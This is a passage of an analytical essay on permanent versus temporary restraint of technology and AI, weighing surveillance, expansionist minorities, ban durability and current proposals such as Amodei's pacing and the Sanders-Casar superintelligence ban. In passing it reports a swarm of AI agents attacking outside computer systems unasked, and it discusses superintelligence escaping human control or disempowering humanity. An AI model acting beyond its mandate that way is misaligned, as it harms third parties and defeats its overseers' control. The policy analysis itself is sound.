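The vulnerable world hypothesis seems to support halting technology, because a society that stops developing new technologies will never invent one that destroys it. But a halt would need policing too, and how much would depend on where the authorities could intervene. They could inspect a few hundred giant factories without monitoring people's homes, whereas enforcing a ban on research that one person could do with a laptop might require something close to the mass surveillance Bostrom describes. A society that halted after discovering an easily made weapon, but before discovering a defence, might have to watch everyone for as long as the society lasted.

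The physicist Max Tegmark describes two ways of maintaining restraint in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In one scenario, which he names after Orwell's *1984*, a worldwide surveillance state run by humans bans research that could lead to superintelligence. In the other, which he calls reversion, people return to simple farming. In his version, an engineered pandemic reduces the population to about 100 million and kills everyone who understands science, and robots then remove the cities, factories and roads before destroying themselves. A ban no longer has to be enforced after that, because the survivors don't remember what it was for.

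Tegmark's farmers gain a little over a thousand years, about a millionth of Torres's billion. The surveillance state could keep modern comforts, but its power could make the future it protects much worse. A government able to find every secret laboratory could also find every dissident, and a new ruler could inherit the system without sharing its original purpose. The economist Bryan Caplan has suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

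Suppose the small future is worth 1 and extinction 0, and that surveillance removes a 10% risk of extinction. If permanent tyranny is also worth 0, surveillance is worthwhile as long as its chance of leading to tyranny is below 10%. If tyranny is as bad as the small future is good, the limit falls to 5%. Over millions of years, even a very low yearly chance of tyranny would add up to exceed either limit, unless people could overthrow a bad government. But they would need some privacy to organise, and people could use the same privacy to break the ban.

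### A minority that wants to grow

Restraint could also fail because a minority wants more descendants or territory than everyone else. If 0.1% of people belonged to expansionist groups that grew 1% a year faster than the rest, those groups would make up half the population in about 700 years. With an advantage of only 0.01% a year, they would take about 69,000 years, which is still a short time in a billion-year future. The argument is stronger in space, because expansionists would not need to outnumber anyone on Earth. A single group that left and kept spreading could eventually account for nearly all of humanity's descendants.

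This selection argument depends on children taking after their parents. If members of an expansionist group have three children per couple, the group grows by half each generation, but it stops growing if a third of each generation leaves. With nine children per couple, the figure Bostrom gives for the Hutterites, about 78% would have to leave. Ordinary social change could easily absorb one group with the lower birth rate. But social change would have to be extraordinarily consistent to absorb every such group for millions of years, especially since the groups whose children leave least often are the ones that last.

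The argument also fails if someone can stop expansionists from expanding. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* mentions a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single authority at the top of the world order, as a way to coordinate expansion so that the most ruthless groups don't win. The same authority could forbid expansion altogether. Space settlement should be relatively easy to police, because rockets are expensive and everyone can see them take off. A ban on leaving Earth is far more promising by Sandberg's criteria than a ban on dangerous biology, where the equipment may be small and cheap. But once a self-sufficient colony existed beyond the authority's reach, Earth might never regain control.

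Some researchers have wondered whether other civilisations already stay small. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations if intelligent life is common. Haqq-Misra and Baum, in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), suggested that rapid growth may be impossible to sustain, so civilisations either collapse or grow too slowly to have filled the galaxy. Wong and Bartlett, in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022), proposed that a growing planetary civilisation faces crises that arrive faster and faster, until innovation can't keep up. The civilisation then either collapses or gives up growth for stability, which would make it hard to detect from a distance.

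This is a hopeful idea for anyone who wants a small future, but an empty sky is very weak evidence for it. The sky would look the same if there were no other civilisations, or if they all died out early. The selection argument also applies here. If 500 civilisations each had a 99% chance of staying small, the chance that all of them would stay small is less than 1%.

### Keeping the large future open

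In principle, a society that has stayed small for thousands of years could still decide to expand, and it would have lost little by waiting, since Ord estimates that only about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies pass out of reach each year. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* points out that while humanity stays small by choice, a "moral awakening" or cultural change could always lead it to expand.

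People's ability to act on such a change would depend partly on what they still knew. Korzekwa observes that countries that built few nuclear plants lost the chance to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Sandberg reports that secret patents in the United States reduced invention even after the government lifted the secrecy. The effects of a ban can therefore outlast its repeal. A society that wanted to keep the option of resuming development could preserve libraries, train engineers and maintain factories, but these measures would also help anyone who wanted to break the ban.

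Laws have the same problem. Suppose that each generation lasts 30 years and has a 1% chance of repealing the ban. The ban then has about a 3.5% chance of lasting 10,000 years. A billion years would contain some 33 million generations. For the ban to have an even chance of lasting that long, each generation's chance of repealing it would have to be less than 1 in 48 million. Hardly any human institution is that predictable. A rule that each generation may revise is in practice temporary, unless people become almost unanimous and stay that way.

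A locked-in rule might last longer, but the people who wrote it would have to be right about circumstances they couldn't foresee. The danger might disappear, or safety might come to depend on the forbidden technology. Officials may not correct the mistake even where they have the power. Korzekwa notes that regulators take the blame when they approve something harmful but receive little when they block something good. This helps a ban survive whether or not it is still needed.

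Intermediate rules can do better, by making it unlikely that a passing enthusiasm will end the ban while still allowing a lasting change of opinion to end it. If three generations in a row must vote to lift the ban, and each has a 10% chance of doing so, the average wait is about 33,000 years, compared with 300 years when one vote is enough. If the technology later becomes safe and the chance rises to 90%, the average wait from then on is only about 110 years.

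These figures assume that each generation decides independently, but real generations don't. Parents and schools might teach the ban so successfully that nobody ever seriously considered lifting it, or a popular movement might win over three generations in a row before the technology was safe. A government could also ignore the rule. No voting procedure can guarantee that people will keep the ban for exactly as long as they need it. But the persistent expansionist minorities that make permanent restraint so hard to keep up also make it more likely that someone will eventually ask for a vote.

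## Do current proposals to restrain AI accept a small future?

Most current proposals to restrain AI do not accept a small future. They would slow or suspend work on the most powerful systems until people can build them safely, and several cite AI's benefits as a reason for waiting. The main exception is a bill in the United States Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in most intellectual work. But even under that ban, humanity might be able to settle space without superintelligence.

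### What the proposals would stop

Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes one of the mildest proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to.

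Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He outlined possible legislation in November. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the legislation might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI replied that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

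More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked for even less in July, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they called for neither a stop nor a pause. The commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise read the letter as preparation for future coordination. Reece (2026) quotes a passage from it that begins "To realize AI's potential" and later asks for "the option to buy time". That opening suggests the signatories did not want humanity to stay small.

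The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, made a stronger demand in October 2025, when it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions were met. The Center for AI Safety reported that the statement had more than 50,000 signatories. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, had already proposed lasting limits in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would cap computing power to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while allowing AI tools that don't combine all three.

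Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers at their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit large training runs and dangerous research.

The most severe proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 23 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, but the sponsors renewed their call for a ban after Amodei's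 November essay.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing | The speed at which companies improve their most capable models | Developers have had "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", and outside evaluators confirm it |
| Future of Life Institute's statement | All development of superintelligence | "Broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" |
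| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and dangerous research | AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risk |
| Aguirre's limits | Systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence | No fixed date |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Other advanced AI | A new federal department has safety rules and a process for reviewing models |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence | Only repeal |

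A delay of a year or two would have almost no effect on how large humanity could eventually become. By Ord's estimate, about one in 2.5 billion reachable galaxies would pass out of reach during a two-year delay. Amodei's plan is therefore compatible with even the total view, provided that the extra time makes people safer.

### Could a temporary ban become permanent?

A prohibition with conditions for lifting it is temporary only if someone can meet those conditions. In an essay described by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They were criticising Amodei's plan to regulate models case by case, but the same ignorance would make it hard to reach the scientific consensus that the Future of Life Institute requires before its prohibition is lifted.

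The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks the problem may never be solved. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out the argument he made on a podcast. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever made would have to run without a single bug for a century or more while changing itself. If he is right, and "safely" means with a guarantee, the prohibition would last forever.

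However, people rarely require a guarantee before they accept a technology, and the break-even rule does not require one either. The institute's statement does not specify an acceptable level of risk, so its signatories may disagree about when the condition has been met.

A condition that is hard to meet is also very different from one that is impossible to meet. If each decade brought a 5% chance of meeting the conditions for lifting a ban, the ban would last 200 years on average and have about a 0.6% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A person who expects safety research to progress even this slowly can support the prohibition without expecting a small future.

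The prohibition could last even if every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe, because lifting it also requires public support. The public might withhold that support, perhaps because people liked their lives as they were. The statement therefore allows the public to choose a small future, although people can sign it without wanting one.

Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested a different route, in which people first find ways to increase human intelligence so that more capable people can work out how to build superintelligence safely. This would require ambitious technology, including some that H.F. wanted humanity never to pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares want a much longer halt than Amodei does, but they seem to want it partly to protect the large future. Yudkowsky's earlier remark about keeping "a chance of reaching the stars" also fits this reading.

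### Does anyone defend never building it?

Of the current proposals, Sanders and Casar's comes closest to accepting a small future. They justify their ban on superintelligence by the danger that people will lose control of it or use it to kill. But their announcement, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds people "across most domains" or has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity. A system of the first kind would remain illegal even if everyone came to agree that people could control it.

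This does not mean that the bill's supporters accept a small future. Its announcement covers the dangers of AI and the duties of the new department, but not how many people should live in the distant future or whether they should leave Earth. The bill's ban is permanent, but some supporters seem less committed to permanence. The Los Angeles Times quotes a statement supporting the bill in which Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". He objected to the gamble, so better odds might change his mind. Congress could also repeal the ban whenever it had the votes, so the ban is permanent only in the sense that the law includes no way to end it.

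H.F., who wanted to keep the world of 2010, accepted the price more clearly, but soon gave up on restraint as unrealistic.

Others object to superintelligence because of who would hold power. In *AI #196*, thezvi describes a November 2026 debate about "Handoverism", the idea that people would end up handing control of civilisation to AI. thezvi suggests that if people could avoid this only by doing something even worse, perhaps they should not build such systems at all. This objection would apply even if the AI treated everyone kindly, because people might live longer and better than they do now but no longer decide how their societies developed.

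Someone could object to rule by AI, though, and still want humanity to fill the galaxy with self-governing settlements. That person would accept a small future only if humanity could not become large without giving up control.

Torres's 2025 article does not discuss a permanent ban, though Torres invented the billion-year plateau and might be expected to defend one. Torres is "quite skeptical" of the prediction that AI will kill everyone, and examines it only to ask why that outcome would be bad. Torres's view of extinction counts only suffering and early deaths as bad, which implies that a permanent ban would not be wrong merely because it kept the future small. But Torres also has some sympathy for views on which extinction would involve a further loss, so it is unclear how much Torres thinks humanity would lose by staying on the plateau.

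The same article offers another reason to refuse superintelligence. Some philosophers count any descendants with at least our moral status as human, even if they are machines. On that definition, superintelligent machines could replace *Homo sapiens* without causing "human extinction". Torres warns that two people can therefore both want to prevent human extinction while one works to create a successor species that the other finds repugnant. The second person would have reason to oppose building that species no matter how reliably it worked.

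Amodei (2026), by contrast, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that it offers great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. This is a good test because it removes the fear of authoritarian rivals and leaves only the question of what people should want. Thezvi presumes that Amodei would still say no.

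### What would a permanent ban cost?

The most immediate harm from restraint would be delayed medical progress. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Torres cites estimates that heart disease kills 18.5 million people a year and cancer kills 10 million. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would result in 28.5 million deaths, or about 0.36% of the world's population.

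That makes a short delay fairly easy to justify. If a one-year delay reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.36 percentage points, it would save more lives than would be lost by waiting, even counting only people alive today. A two-year delay would need to reduce the risk by about 0.7 points. These figures overstate the case for speed, because new treatments take time to reach patients and many of the people saved would be old. Bostrom does a similar calculation with years of life in his 2026 paper on timing.

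A permanent ban is harder to defend on these grounds because the number of lives lost keeps growing. If ordinary medicine made no progress against the two diseases, they would kill about 1.1 billion people over 40 years without advanced AI. But ordinary medicine would surely make some progress, and doctors could keep using any AI the ban allowed.

How much AI that would be depends on the definition. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) cites a summary of the bill with a much broader definition than the one in the announcement. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. This might include some systems that already exist. In November 2026, for instance, thezvi reported that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved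 the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Researchers would still have remarkable tools if the ban covered only systems well above that level, but banning everything near it could set science back.

Supporters of a large future also object that AI may be the technology most able to produce one. It could speed up research on rockets, closed habitats and everything else settlers would need. The usual reply is correct that a ban on one technology leaves the others free, but they might advance far more slowly without AI.

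Slower research would not matter much over a long enough future. Suppose superintelligence could do in ten years the research that would take people 10,000. If people did that research themselves, and then expanded as far as superintelligence would have let them, the delay would put only about 0.0002% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. They would have to survive the other dangers of those 10,000 years without superintelligence to protect them, but they would not have chosen a small future. A permanent ban on superintelligence leads to a small future only if people need superintelligence to settle space, or if the ban is extended to other technologies.

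The total view still gives a reason to object. On Bostrom's figures, a future in which computers ran most minds would contain about 10^20 times as many lives as one of biological people spread across space. A ban on superintelligence might rule out the more populous future, especially if the law treated a human mind running at high speed on a computer as superintelligence. Someone who adds up lives would then regard even a humanity spread across billions of galaxies as a tiny fraction of what was possible, though hardly anyone else would call it small.

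The ban might also lead to restrictions on other technologies. One worry raised in the discussion of *Cosmic NIMBYs* was that campaigns against AI could create a lasting hostility to growth. Campaigners need public support, and they may win it by persuading people that technology companies are reckless in general. A government department with the power to inspect AI companies might later seek power over other industries.

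The treaties against biological weapons and blinding lasers did not turn the public against biology or lasers. But fear of nuclear weapons probably contributed to opposition to nuclear power, even though the two technologies have different uses. How far a norm spreads may therefore depend less on the text of the ban than on the reasons people learn for it. If the reason for restraining AI is that we can't yet control it, later generations will have a reason to reconsider when they can. But the principle that people should not try to create anything greater than themselves could also count against longer lives and settlements on other planets.

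Stating the conditions for lifting a ban could make it easier to end. If the public has heard from the start that the ban should end once superintelligence is safe and widely wanted, someone who later proposes ending it can point to the original terms. Under a permanent ban, that person would have to argue that the founders were wrong.

President Trump rejects restraint because he wants growth now. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". His desire for growth is no reason to reject a short delay that improves the odds of survival, because an extinct humanity would not grow. It counts more strongly against a permanent ban.

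### Is the disagreement about values?

If supporters and opponents of restraint want different futures, they might still disagree about restraint after agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Koçak and colleagues studied where arguments about AI risk diverge, using nearly every episode of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's arguments into premises, including unstated ones, and a third combined their results. The premises were sorted into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The researchers then had the models compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and found 7,526 pairs with contradictory conclusions.

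For each pair, the models looked for "root" disagreements, those that did not depend on any other. On average, 40% of these were about causes and 26% about forecasts. Only 11% were about values, although values made up about 17% of the premises.

Much of the debate concerned whether AI would protect people or displace them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expected personal assistants to block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. He also thought AI would improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures. Twelve speakers made one of the pessimists' main arguments, that a superintelligence might pursue goals that left no place for humans. Yampolskiy added that humanity would get no second chance. He and LeCun both regarded extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about whether it was likely.

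Amodei and Yudkowsky both seem to want a future with advanced AI. But Amodei thinks a year or two of extra work could make an enormous difference, while Yudkowsky expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Evidence about AI could reduce this disagreement.

People may still disagree about the small future. The guests were mostly arguing about whether AI would destroy humanity, an outcome almost everyone opposes. Two people could agree on the exact risk and still disagree about whether a billion good years on Earth would be enough. Koçak and colleagues found more disagreement about values and definitions when guests discussed AI companions, where much of the argument depended on what counts as genuine human connection. That sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Still, an argument about what counts as a good human future might well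 involve more of this kind of disagreement.

Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but models may still miss values that speakers never express. Podcast guests are also not a representative sample of the public.

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured the current course of fast development with little regulation. The 64% includes both people who want a temporary ban and people who want a permanent one, so we can't tell how many would give up superhuman AI forever.

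In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults earlier that year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Data security is a much more ordinary concern than extinction, and many of those who wanted the rules may have had a delay of months in mind.

Neither question mentioned how long humanity might last, how many people might live or whether they would ever leave Earth. Someone who hoped humanity would settle the galaxy safely could have given the same answers as someone who wanted everyone to stay on Earth forever.
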